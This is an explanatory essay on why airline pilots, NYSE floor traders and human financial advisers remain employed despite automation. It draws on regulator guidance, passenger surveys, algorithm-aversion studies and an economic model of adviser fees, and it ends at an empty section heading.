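# Why people are kept in jobs that automation could largely do: pilots, traders and financial advisers

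## What automation does in cockpits and markets, and what people still do

Airline pilots, stock traders and financial advisers work in fields where software now does most of the routine work. An autopilot controls a typical airliner for most of its time in the air, algorithms send most of the orders that reach a stock exchange, and a computer program can choose and manage an investor's whole portfolio for a small fee. Yet large passenger airliners still carry at least two pilots, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) still has traders on its floor, and many investors pay a human adviser several times what the software would cost. A retained role is a job that a person still holds although automation can do most of its routine tasks.

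The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, estimates that pilots use automation 90% of the time in flight, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The Office also found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand, so the estimate is rough. The percentage must also vary with the length of the flight, since ten minutes of hand-flying is a sixth of a one-hour flight and less than 2% of a ten-hour one. It also measures time, which is a poor guide to how much of a pilot's job automation has taken over.

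### One flight, gate to gate

Before the aircraft leaves the gate, the two pilots review the weather, the fuel and the state of the aircraft. They also set up the flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and works out how to follow it. The airline can upload the route or the pilots can type it in, but the FAA wants the pilots to check it either way. Its guidance document for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends "reasonableness checks", quick comparisons with rough estimates that would expose a large error.

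The pilots also divide the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path and speed, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the same instruments, keeps track of what air traffic controllers have said, does most of the other tasks and speaks up if the aircraft strays. Either the captain or the first officer can be the pilot flying, and they can swap roles mid-flight with a spoken handover.

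Pilots taxi by hand, following a controller's directions. On nearly every airliner they also take off by hand, often while an autothrottle controls the engine power. US rules forbid them to use the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off, unless the FAA has approved a lower height for the aircraft.

Automation of the take-off has just begun. On November 30, 2026, Embraer announced that Brazil's regulator had certified an automatic take-off system for its E195-E2, the first airliner to get one. According to Charpentreau (2026), in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*, the system engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off position, raises the nose at the right speed and controls pitch in the initial climb. The pilots still keep the aircraft on the runway centreline, with some automatic help from the rudder. The regulator first had to write a special condition,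 because its performance standards were based on a pilot raising the nose. The approval covers Brazil only. The FAA had proposed its own conditions in October, and Embraer named no date for airline service, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*.

Once the pilots switch on the autopilot, it moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a programmed path. When connected to the flight management system, it can follow the stored route for hours. When a controller orders a different heading or altitude, the pilots usually dial the new value into a panel and the autopilot flies to it. Airlines require their crews to use the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may pass each other with 1,000 feet of vertical separation, half the old minimum.

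The crew's work in these hours is harder to see. They decide whether to go round a storm, compare the fuel left with the plan and talk to controllers. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, features a conference talk by the computer scientist Sami Makaleinen, who adds tasks unrelated to steering: dealing with airline dispatchers, sorting out gate problems and coordinating the cabin crew's response to a disruptive passenger. Pilots also check their perceptions with each other, including what a controller just said and whether a noise was odd.

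Pilots' main task is monitoring. The FAA considers the pilot flying to be "always engaged in flying the aircraft", even with the autopilot on, and two of its training examples show what that involves. In one, a pilot has changed the programmed route and expects a level turn to the right, but the aircraft rolls left and begins to pitch up. The pilot should disconnect the automation at once and fly by hand. In the other, the aircraft sinks slightly below its approach path and loses speed, but the automation has already detected wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and switched to commands for escaping it. In that case it is best for the pilot to leave the automation alone. Much of the skill is in telling such cases apart within seconds. The procedure for the pilot monitoring is to point out the deviation, suggest a correction, and take the controls if two successive challenges get no response.

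Pilots make most landings manually. SlashGear's *Can Autopilot Land A Plane On Its Own?* explains that automatic landing, or autoland, covers the descent to the runway, the flare (raising the nose just before the wheels touch) and the touchdown. It requires suitable equipment at the airport and a crew qualified to supervise it, and is used mainly in poor visibility. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Let George Fly the Plane*, an airline pilot describes needing it only once, in fog at Los Angeles. Dispatchers requested the pilot's other automatic landings to keep the aircraft certified for the procedure. In Los Angeles, the automation landed the aircraft, but the pilots then had to find their own way to the gate when they could barely see the taxiway lights.

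Some small aircraft have gone further, with a system Garmin designed to land the plane when nobody on board can fly it. Embraer's Phenom 300EV became the first light jet certified with the system, called Emergency Autoland, according to AviTrader's *Phenom 300EV secures triple certification*.

Airline pilots have their hands on the controls for only a small part of a flight, usually just take-off and landing. The automation follows a path that the pilots choose. They change the path when a controller or a storm requires it, and judge whether the aircraft is still following it. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, calls the idea that airliners fly themselves a misconception in *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you* (2024). He has jobs to defend, but the regulator's guidance supports him on this point.

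### Orders, auctions and portfolios

In stock trading, computers work with much less supervision. If a pension fund wants to buy half a million of a company's shares, a single order of that size would drive up the price, so a trader picks an algorithm and sets limits, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The algorithm splits the order into hundreds of smaller ones and sends them to several exchanges over the day, where other computers match them with sellers. Nobody approves the individual trades, but the trader can stop the algorithm.

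People play a more visible part at 4 p.m., when the US exchanges hold their closing auctions. These auctions collect buy and sell orders and execute them together at one price, which becomes the day's official closing price. They matched $55.5 billion a day in the second quarter of 2024, or 9.44% of the value of all US share trading, according to NYSE figures.

The NYSE is the only US stock exchange that still runs a trading floor, where people trade alongside electronic orders. Some of these floor traders are brokers, who act for clients. Others work for market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell on their own account so that other traders can always find someone to deal with. The NYSE assigns each listed stock a designated market maker, which must keep trading in it fair and orderly and helps set the auction price. Exchange rules limit its discretion in setting that price. According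 to a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission (2026), the exchange asked in February 2026 to loosen these rules for exchange-traded products (mostly funds that trade like shares), so that a market maker could go outside the usual price limits based on its own calculation of the fund's value.

Floor brokers handle a large share of the NYSE's closing auction. In *NYSE Closing Auction*, Lichoulas (2025), a data scientist at the exchange, found that D-Orders, which only floor brokers may submit, made up about 60% of the order volume waiting just before the close in large NYSE-listed companies in September 2025. Most other traders must enter their closing orders by 3:50 p.m., while a D-Order can arrive as late as ten seconds before 4:00. A client who wants those extra minutes has to use a floor broker, so the 60% share is not strong evidence that clients value a human trader. Brokers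 also now rely on software to enter these orders. They put 69.3% of D-Orders through outside order-management systems in August 2024, and have put all of them through such systems since the end of August 2025. Lichoulas credits these systems with making later entry easier, as the share of D-Orders arriving in the last ten seconds allowed rose from 4.45% to 13.4%. It is hard to tell from the volume how much judgement brokers still add.

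Financial advice is available with or without a human adviser, which makes it easier to compare what software and people do. A robo-adviser is software that chooses and manages a client's investments. It collects the client's age, income, goals and tolerance for losses, assigns a mix of funds, buys them, and trades again to restore the mix when market movements shift it. A hybrid service runs the same kind of software and adds access to a human adviser. The adviser mostly talks with clients about questions such as whether they can afford to retire at 60, what to do with an inheritance, and why selling everything after a crash might be a bad idea.

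### Tasks and roles

A pilot's role is a set of tasks, such as holding an altitude, that an employer gives to one person along with responsibility for how they turn out. Much confusion about automation comes from counting the tasks that can be automated and drawing conclusions about the whole role.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which machines can do a share β of all tasks, and a job disappears only when machines can do every one of its τ core tasks. If the core tasks are a random draw from all tasks, the probability of that is β^τ. When β is 95%, the chance of full automation is 60% for a job with 10 core tasks, 36% for one with 20, and about 8% for one with 50. Real jobs are less safe than the formula suggests, because tasks within one job tend to resemble each other, so a machine that can do nineteen of them is more likely than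 average to be able to do the twentieth.

A task that still needs a person doesn't protect a job if the employer can combine the remaining tasks from ten jobs into one. Whether that works depends on how hard the tasks are to separate. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) point out that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks, and distinguish two kinds of job. In a weak bundle, the employer can split off the tasks a machine does well, and the person's job shrinks to the rest. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be reassigned separately, so the machine improves the work and the person stays. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists three things that can make tasks hard to separate: a need to synchronise actions, knowledge gained in one task that helps with another, and results that can only be measured jointly.

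By this test, a pilot's job looks like a strong bundle. A pilot who may have to take over in an emergency needs to know what the aircraft has been doing for the past ten minutes, and learns this by monitoring it. Executing routine stock orders seems only weakly bundled with the rest of a broker's job, since a broker can hand them to an algorithm and lose little that matters for other tasks. That would fit with trading floors emptying while pilots stayed in cockpits.

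Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a similar result in *O-Ring Automation* by modelling how the quality of each task affects the whole product. Their model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so if nineteen are perfect and the twentieth is half as good as it should be, the whole product is half as good. Automating the nineteen therefore makes the twentieth more valuable and gives the worker more time for it. Forecasts that simply average each task's exposure to automation will overstate job losses.

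None of these models implies that everyone keeps their job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) notes that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating a less expert one beside it. This happened at airlines, where many older airliners carried a flight engineer to look after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Automation took over most of that work, the two pilots took on the rest, and the flight engineer's job was eliminated.

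### Reasons for keeping the person, and how to test them

There are two main arguments for keeping people in these jobs. The first is that customers have more confidence in a service when a person is present, whether or not that person lowers the risk. The second is that a person can handle rare, serious failures that the automation's designers did not plan for.

Either could be true of a job that survives for some other reason. The law may require the person, as it does with the two-pilot minimum on large airliners, in which case the second pilot's presence is not evidence of what passengers want or what safety needs. A firm may also prefer to have someone in charge because of liability, since courts and regulators look for such a person when something goes badly wrong. Job protection may be another reason. Ambrosi's union represents more than 78,000 pilots and campaigns against smaller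 crews; he replies that the manufacturers who favour them are after profit. Both sides have an interest, so their claims need checking against the evidence, but that interest alone doesn't justify dismissing either. The explanations also overlap, since legislators may have written a staffing rule because they feared unforeseen failures.

Telling them apart means working out what would have happened without the person. Ambrosi cites a case of the kind pilots' unions often rely on: in 2023 two FedEx pilots, approaching Austin in dense fog, avoided a collision with a Southwest Airlines jet. The episode shows that two pilots were enough, but to show that both were necessary, one would have to know how a single pilot would have done with the equipment an airline would install before letting anyone fly alone. The 2009 ditching in the Hudson River raises the same question. The comparison should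 also include accidents that a crew caused and a machine would have avoided. Reassurance can be tested by offering customers a cheaper service without the person and seeing what they choose, which may differ from what they tell a pollster.

In 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19, while Nasdaq, which has no floor, kept operating as before. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch compared stocks on the two exchanges before and after the closure. The University at Buffalo (2023) reported that pricing errors in NYSE stocks rose by 2–6% after the floor traders left. The pandemic disrupted both markets, so looking at NYSE stocks alone would have attributed some of the general turmoil to the closure. Comparing them with Nasdaq stocks removes that part, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved alike.

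Even with this good design, the results may not apply to an exchange that abolishes its floor permanently, because the NYSE closed its floor in an emergency and kept a market designed around having one. An exchange that planned to do without floor traders could first rewrite its auction rules, for instance to let everyone enter orders until the last ten seconds.

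## Whether passengers want a pilot on board

Suppose an airline secretly disconnects the cockpit controls and lets software fly the aircraft. The pilots still board in uniform and make the usual announcements, so passengers feel as confident as ever, even though the pilots could not intervene in an emergency. Now suppose the airline sells the flight as pilotless but hides a qualified pilot with working controls in the cockpit. That pilot might one day save the aircraft, but does not reassure the passengers, because they do not know anyone is there.

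On an ordinary flight, a pilot's presence reassures passengers and may also make the flight safer, so a passenger who tells a pollster that she wants a pilot could be asking for either reassurance or safety. The disconnected pilot provides only reassurance, and only until passengers find out. Most passengers presumably find a pilot reassuring because they think the pilot could do something in an emergency. Two experiments reviewed in *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (2023) are consistent with this. In one, having a supervising pilot on board an autonomous passenger drone made a difference to participants, while in the other, the offer of a flight attendant did not.

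Reassuring passengers can justify keeping pilots only if four things are true. Passengers must prefer to have a pilot on board, and they must be willing to pay for one. They must still prefer it after they have first flown without one. And their preference must deserve to count even where it is based on a mistaken view of the risk.

### What passengers say they prefer

In 2017 the Swiss bank UBS asked 8,000 people about flying without a pilot. Swissinfo reported that 54% said they were unlikely to take such a flight and 17% said they were likely to. Younger people were more willing. IBTimes UK reported that 27% of those aged 18 to 24 and 31% of those aged 25 to 34 would be happy to board. UBS found this encouraging for the industry because it assumed these people would stay open-minded as they got older.

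Stephen Rice and Scott Winter of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University have spent years measuring people's willingness to fly, and summarise their work in Undark's *As Aviation Becomes Automated, Passengers Still Want Human Pilots*. In 2014 they found people much more willing to fly with a pilot in the cockpit than with one controlling the aircraft from the ground or with no pilot at all. In a larger US study in 2018, just under 30% were willing to fly on an autonomous airliner and about 60% were unwilling. Those who were willing tended to be familiar with automation and to think the flight would be fun.

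Passengers dislike remote control even though a remote pilot is still human. Perhaps they doubt the radio link, or perhaps they want the person in charge to share the risk of a crash. But some people in British focus groups said they would worry less if someone on the ground could override the computer.

In a more recent survey, *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), 23% of 312 passengers said they would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft, and 61% said they were unlikely to. Researchers at Kingston University London recruited the respondents online and through social media, and 93% were aged 18 to 34. The survey is therefore a poor guide to passengers in general, but it can be roughly compared with UBS's results for young people eight years earlier. The share willing to board was slightly lower in the Kingston survey. The two surveys differ in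 wording and countries covered, so this doesn't prove that attitudes have hardened, but it doesn't support the idea that each new generation of adults is more willing.

In older surveys, the share of people willing to fly without a pilot rose and then fell. Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, cite a 2003 survey in which 10.5% would do so and a 2015 survey in which 34.8% probably would. A later UBS survey found 17%. Much of this variation must come from differences in the questions and samples. In all three surveys, most respondents did not say yes, and Vance et al. (2019), in *Autonomous Airliners Anytime Soon?*, also put reliable acceptance below 50%.

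Pilots' unions have commissioned polls with more lopsided results. Ambrosi, the union president, wrote in Fortune (2024) that nearly 80% of US adults would feel less safe on a remotely operated aircraft. He also cited a poll for the International Transport Workers' Federation in which 76% of respondents worldwide said they would be uncomfortable without a pilot on board. Petersen (2023) reported in *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?* that 89% of respondents to a pilots' association poll in Australia said they would feel less safe with one pilot instead of two or more.

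The wording of the questions probably affects these numbers more than who paid for them. Someone can feel slightly less safe with one pilot and still book the flight, as plenty of people do when turbulence is forecast. When Stewart and Harris asked 117 people in Britain whether they would be willing to take a short single-pilot flight, 45.9% said yes. Their sample was small and self-selected, but even a perfect sample could produce both this result and the numbers on feeling less safe.

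### Fog, autopilots and a change of wording

Surveys about pilotless airliners ask people to imagine something they have never seen, but Wynns and Amir, in *From Fear to Trust*, asked about the ordinary autopilot. They began by asking 885 people to rate how safe they would feel in 12 situations during air travel. One randomly chosen group read that a human pilot was flying, another read that the autopilot was, and a control group read nothing about either. People were most averse to the autopilot in conditions such as night landings and low visibility.

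Wynns and Amir then ran two larger experiments, with 1,191 and 1,240 people, and registered their plans in advance. Participants imagined landing at night in fog, with the same three versions of who was flying. They felt less safe with the autopilot. The effect was about the same regardless of how anxious or educated people were, or how often they flew.

This result suggests that passengers' feelings are a poor guide to safety, since airlines rely on automatic landing most in fog, and for good reason. It also suggests that flying more often doesn't remove the aversion. One explanation is that passengers don't realize how much of a flight is automated, so even frequent flyers can credit the pilot for what the automation did. Rice and Winter put hand flying at three to six minutes of a typical Boeing or Airbus flight, and report that people greatly overestimate it.

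In a final experiment, 1,208 people read about the same foggy landing, flown by a human pilot, by the autopilot, or by the two working as a team. The team description made people feel safer than the autopilot description did, and less worried that the pilot wasn't paying attention. Wynns and Amir used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step, and concluded that people felt safer because they were less worried about the pilot's attention.

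Airlines could get this effect with their existing equipment, and the team description is the more accurate of the two because pilots do supervise automatic landings. Part of the reported preference for human flying therefore seems to be a fear that pilots have stopped watching. However, participants rated imagined flights online within a few minutes, so their ratings show which description is more comforting but not whether anyone would change a booking because of it.

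### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on a person when an algorithm would do better. The name comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, on questions such as how well business school applicants would do as students, and could earn money for accuracy. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

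People who hadn't seen the model err were quite ready to use it, so the finding is narrower than its name suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in their paper *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The effect was weaker when the alternative to the algorithm was their own judgement, and national security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did.

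Later work helps to reconcile the two. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger, Adam, Rühr and Benlian compared familiar and unfamiliar advisers. People relied on an unfamiliar adviser equally whether it was a human or an algorithm. Once they had got to know an adviser and seen it make mistakes, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human. This difference disappeared when they were shown that the algorithm could learn from its mistakes.

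If that carries over to aircraft, a pilotless airline's trouble would start with its first accident, because passengers would lose more confidence after a software failure than after an equally deadly crew mistake, even if the software had a better overall record. None of these experiments put lives at risk, so the size of the effect in aviation is a guess.

Research on self-driving cars is more closely related. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that people demanded extremely high levels of safety from the cars before they would use them. The researchers attributed this to algorithm aversion and to drivers' common belief that they drive better than average. That belief should matter less in the air, since few passengers think they could fly the plane themselves. Passengers may still want a pilot because they trust pilots. In AP-NORC's February 2025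 poll, *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation*, Americans had more confidence in pilots to keep air travel safe than in anyone else they were asked about.

### What they would pay

In a YouGov poll of 1,002 US adults, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience. The result doesn't show how much more they would pay for a human driver, which may be very little.

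Half of UBS's respondents said they would not buy a pilotless ticket even if it were cheaper. *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft* (Nusca, 2017) reports the bank's estimate that pilotless aircraft could save the industry up to $35 billion a year, most of it in pilots' pay. If airlines passed the savings on, fares might fall by an average of 11% in the United States and 4% in Europe, the South China Morning Post reported. On a return fare of $351, the world average in 2017, that would be $39 or $14. Anyone who really would turn down such a discount is in effect willing to pay that much for a crew. Removing only one of the two pilots would save less, so keeping the second pilot would cost passengers less.

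In *Mode choice behavior analysis of air transport*, Lee, Kim and Sim (2019) modelled how travellers would choose between an ordinary airliner and a remotely piloted one. The remotely piloted flight had to be cheaper to compete, and the discount had to be larger for women, older people and frequent travellers. The larger discount for frequent travellers is a further sign that flying often doesn't make people indifferent to whether a pilot is on board.

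In Stewart and Harris's focus groups, some people would accept a single pilot for a cheaper ticket, while one would "rather pay more and be super safe". Their survey asked about fares 20% and 50% lower. Answers about price, trust in the technology and the pilot's condition together correctly classified 86.2% of respondents as willing, unwilling or undecided. This result is less impressive because most of the statements used to classify people already asked about willingness, in the form "if the fare were half price, I would be willing to fly".

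All of this evidence is stated preference, meaning what people say they would choose. There is no evidence of revealed preference, meaning what they choose when they have to pay and live with the result, because the law requires two pilots and no airline can offer a cheaper pilotless flight. The stated answers could be wrong in either direction. People may exaggerate their caution when it doesn't raise their fare, or they may say they would fly without a pilot and then refuse to board.

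Pilotless flights could be commercially viable even if most travellers opposed them, because an airline only needs enough passengers to fill its aircraft. If the 17% in the UBS survey meant what they said, they could fill many flights on busy routes, while everyone else paid a little more to fly with a pilot. On routes with one flight a day, the airline would have to choose between the two.

### Lifts and trains without operators

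The best evidence on whether such a preference lasts comes from machines that no longer have operators. Lifts that passengers could work themselves existed by about 1900, but many people distrusted them, and buildings kept employing operators for another half-century, as Steve Henn of NPR recounted in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (2015). In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers shut down much of the city's business, which gave owners a strong reason to do without operators. Manufacturers fitted emergency telephones and prominent stop buttons, and advertised how easy the new lifts were to use.

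The operators then disappeared, and so did the demand for them. A few expensive buildings kept theirs as a courtesy, but hardly anyone today feels unsafe in a lift without one. A poll in 1940 might well have found a majority against unattended lifts, but it would not have predicted attitudes in 1970. However, building owners made the change and passengers' only alternative was the stairs, so passengers never revealed a preference by choosing between attended and unattended lifts at different prices.

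Driverless metros give passengers more of a choice, since most cities also have buses, taxis and other lines. Lille opened one in 1983, and Paris opened its driverless Line 14 in 1998. By the end of 2012 Paris had also converted Line 1, one of its busiest, which had run with drivers for more than a century, and people kept riding it. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without a driver in a cab since 1987, though a member of staff on each train looks after the doors and can drive it if necessary.

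Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. But most are uncomfortable with self-driving cars, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports, although they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human drivers. The lack of a driver therefore can't be their only concern. Familiarity could help explain the difference, as could the fact that trains run on tracks.

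*Why pilots are safe from automation (for now)* (2019), an opinion piece in The Next Web, is more sceptical about metros. It argues that most trains still have operators, half a century after automated ones first ran, because people won't trust automation in an emergency, such as someone jumping onto the track. Distrust may be part of the reason, but converting an old line also means buying new signalling, negotiating with drivers' unions and often installing platform doors, which would slow automation even if passengers didn't care.

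Early evidence from cars also suggests that comfort comes with experience. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults, of whom 5% had ridden in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of those riders would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden in one. Some of the gap must come from selection, because people who are terrified of driverless cars don't get into them. Pew would have had to survey the same people before and after their first ride to separate selection from the effect of experience. The other 60% of riders had taken a trip without being very comfortable about it, and driverless taxis are finding paying customers in a country where 71% are uncomfortable with the idea.

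### How far this carries over to aircraft

A lift or a train can deal with most faults by stopping. Engineers can design the brakes to engage when the power or the control system fails, and passengers then wait for help, perhaps for an hour. An airliner at 35,000 feet can't stop, so after a serious fault a person or system on board (or on the ground, if the communication link holds) must keep it flying, choose a runway and land. Passengers who accept a driverless train but refuse a pilotless aircraft may be responding sensibly to that difference.

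Passengers would find it harder to get used to pilotless planes than to automatic lifts. A nervous passenger in 1950 could ride an automatic lift for one floor, with a stop button within reach, and try it again the same afternoon. Small faults were common and mostly harmless, so people saw that a lift could fail without hurting them. A passenger on a pilotless flight couldn't get off until it landed. Serious failures would be very rare, but the first might kill everyone on board and make news around the world, and research on algorithm aversion suggests that people would be slow to forgive it.

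A good safety record could still change minds. In the Kingston survey, 78% were likely or highly likely to fly on a pilotless aircraft if its record were better than that of human-flown ones, compared with the 23% who would board without that assurance. But such a record takes a long time to establish. Suppose airliners with crews have one fatal accident in five million flights. A pilotless fleet with the same rate would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of completing 15 million flights without one. The fleet would therefore need roughly that many flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Five hundred aircraft each making five flights a day would take more than 16 years to complete them.

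Airlines could build up part of the safety record by carrying cargo, which the Kingston researchers recommend as a first step. Passengers may also come to accept pilotless planes without statistical proof, as most people got used to lifts without ever seeing an accident rate. *Single Pilot Airline Operations* (Harris, 2023) quotes Charles Toups, a Boeing research executive, who thought it would be a "couple of decades" before passengers would accept even a single pilot. The history of lifts and metros suggests that the preference for a pilot would probably fade as people saw pilotless flights pass without incident. That history is much less useful for judging how long this would take, or how many passengers an airline would lose in the meantime.

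### When the preference rests on a mistake

The economist Paul Portney described a version of this problem in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). The people of an imaginary town believe that a natural substance in their drinking water causes cancer. Each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed, but the world's ten best risk assessors all find it harmless. Portney asks whether the official in charge should install a treatment system.

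One argument for spending residents' money to relieve their fear of a substance is that the fear is unpleasant whether or not the substance is harmful, and the money is theirs. The same goes for a passenger who spends a four-hour flight gripping the armrest. Her fear may also endanger her. If she drives because the aircraft has no pilot, she takes on the much higher risk of a long road journey. An airline or regulator that ignores her fear because it is mistaken could end up with more deaths.

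The argument against keeping pilots to reassure passengers is that if passengers are wrong to think the aircraft needs them, there are cheaper ways to address that mistake than paying pilots indefinitely. Wynns and Amir made people feel safer about a landing in fog by rewriting its description. Paying for reassurance can also reinforce the mistake, since passengers may reasonably take the presence of two pilots as a sign that experts think the aircraft needs them. And where the law requires a crew, every passenger pays for it, including those who would have preferred a lower fare.

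Much depends on whether people would still want a pilot if they had the facts. In the Kingston survey, 19% were still unlikely to fly even if pilotless aircraft had the better safety record. Asked about their wider worries, 26% chose humans losing control to robots and AI, and 24% chose job losses. A better accident rate doesn't address those concerns, and they deserve as much consideration as any other preference about how to live. But they are weak grounds for a rule about cockpit crews, because there are other ways to protect pilots' jobs.

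It is also too early to say that most passengers are mistaken to want a pilot, because no airline has flown passengers without one and there is no accident rate to judge by. They are wrong about how much pilots fly by hand, and probably wrong to be more nervous about an automatic landing in fog than a manual one. Some of their reasons for wanting a pilot are also poor. The 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, came up in every one of Stewart and Harris's focus groups as an argument against flying with one pilot, although that aircraft had two. Any designer would have to take other reasons seriously, such as the risk that a lone pilot has a heart attack. A passenger who wants a pilot because an untested system might meet a situation its designers never considered is making a claim about safety, and whether she is right depends on what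 pilots do in such situations.

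## Why investors pay for a human adviser

Investors regularly choose whether to pay extra for a human, a choice airline passengers have never had because no airline can sell a cheaper flight without pilots. They can manage their own savings, pay a small fee for a robo-adviser, or pay more for a service that includes a person. Wealthfront sells software alone, while Vanguard, one of the largest US fund managers, sells a hybrid service. Quartz reported that Betterment began as an all-digital service and later added human advisers to its premium plans. According to Brookings, firms add a person to attract people who don't trust algorithms alone with large decisions.

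Clients who pay for professional help don't, on average, get better investment results. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) cites estimates that the average mutual fund trails a passive strategy by about 0.65% a year after fees. Some studies that also count broker and adviser fees find that investors trail an index fund by 2% a year. Many clients stay anyway, which suggests that they want something besides returns.

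### The Money Doctors model

Gennaioli and colleagues assume that many people hire a manager because they are too nervous to take financial risks alone, whereas economists usually assume that investors want a better combination of risk and return. The researchers compare advisers to doctors. Patients have little idea how to treat themselves, and they prefer a doctor they trust even for routine advice that any other doctor would give. Investors' trust in a manager comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising more than from past performance. It differs from confidence that the manager won't steal the money, which most US fund investors can take for granted.

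In the model, an investor divides her wealth between a safe asset, such as a bank account, and a risky one, such as a fund of shares. Call the extra return she expects from the risky asset R, its variance v, and the adviser's fee f, a percentage of the sum in the risky asset. If she puts a share x of her wealth into it, the arrangement is worth this much to her:

x(R − f) − (a/2)x²v

The first term is her expected gain after the fee. The second is her discomfort from the risk, where a measures how much risk bothers her. A trusted adviser lowers a and changes nothing else. Her best choice is x = (R − f)/(av), which is worth (R − f)²/(2av).

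Suppose shares return 5% a year more than the bank, with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%). An investor on her own, with a = 4, puts 0.05/(4 × 0.04), or 31%, of her wealth into shares. She values this as much as a guaranteed extra 0.78% of her wealth a year. If she hires an adviser who lowers a to 2 and charges 1% of the sum invested, she puts 50% into shares and values this at 1.0% of her wealth a year after the fee. She would prefer the adviser to investing alone at any fee up to about 1.46%.

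The adviser in this example has no skill at picking shares, so after the fee, every dollar the client has in shares earns less than the market. But she puts more money in shares than she would without the adviser, so her expected gain over the bank rises from 1.56% to 2.0% of her wealth. A client can therefore underperform the market and still think the fee is worth paying. The published model makes the stronger assumption that people take no risk at all without an adviser, although its results only require that they take more risk with one.

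In the model, two advisers compete, and each can charge a fee for a fund the other could offer for less, because each investor trusts one of them more than the other. In equilibrium both charge θ/(1 + θ) × R/2, where R is the extra return and θ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far investors' trust in the two can differ. If everyone trusts both equally, competition pushes the fee down to the advisers' costs, which the model sets at zero. At the other extreme, the fee is a quarter of the extra return, or 1.25% in the example. The client's anxiety, a, does not appear in the formula, so being more nervous does not raise the percentage she pays.

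### A benefit or a way to sell fees

The client's gain in the example, from 0.78% to 1.0%, comes entirely from her feeling better about risk. The first figure uses her attitude to risk before she hires the adviser (a = 4), and the second uses her attitude afterwards (a = 2). If the same attitude is used for both portfolios, the gain disappears. At a = 4, the 50% portfolio she holds with the adviser is worth nothing after fees, because the penalty for its risk exactly cancels the expected gain. At a = 2, the 31% portfolio she would have held alone is worth 1.17%, more than the 1.0% she gets with the adviser.

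Feeling better is worth something to clients. In a Vanguard survey of more than 12,000 clients, 86% of those with advice reported greater peace of mind, according to InvestmentNews' *Advised investors reclaim serenity and time, Vanguard research finds*. But advice doesn't make shares any less risky. If shares fell by 40%, the client in the example would lose 20% of her wealth, compared with 12.5% if she had invested alone.

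The adviser looks much better if the client would otherwise have left everything in the bank. Bank deposits score zero on both measures, so the advised portfolio matches them on the stricter measure and beats them on the more lenient one. Gennaioli and colleagues similarly argue that even a client who overrates her adviser's expertise may end up objectively better off, because she invests in assets with higher expected returns. They cite a study by Chalmers and Reuter of people whose characteristics made them likely to seek advice. Those who did seek it held portfolios that moved about 0.4 percentage points more for each one-point move in the market. This fits the assumption that advisers get people to take more risk, though the people who sought advice may already have been more willing to take risks.

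*Money Doctors* is less flattering to advisers when it considers clients with mistaken beliefs. Suppose a client is too optimistic about a fashionable investment, such as internet shares in the late 1990s. Both the fee an adviser can charge and the sum she invests rise in proportion to the return she expects, so the adviser's profit rises with the square of that return. If she overestimates it by 20%, he makes 44% more profit. An adviser who talks her out of it earns less, and his reputation for good results only partly makes up for that, since trusting clients are slow to move to better performers. Gennaioli and colleagues cite an audit study in which advisers steered investors towards funds in recently successful sectors. Other researchers found that clients who relied more on advice traded more and bought more of the products that salespeople had incentives to sell. Replacing the adviser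 with software doesn't remove the incentive to indulge clients' mistakes if the software's owner charges a percentage in the same way.

Clients might knowingly accept slightly lower returns in exchange for calm, but many seem to believe they are getting higher returns as well. Vanguard's *Quantifying the investor's view on the value of human and robo-advice* (2022) drew on a survey of more than 1,500 US investors with a human adviser, a digital service or both. These investors thought human advice added 5% a year to their portfolio's performance, and digital advice 3%. Five per cent is the entire extra return on shares in the example above. To the extent that clients pay the fee because they expect this gain, they are mistaken about what they are getting.

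### What an adviser adds to software

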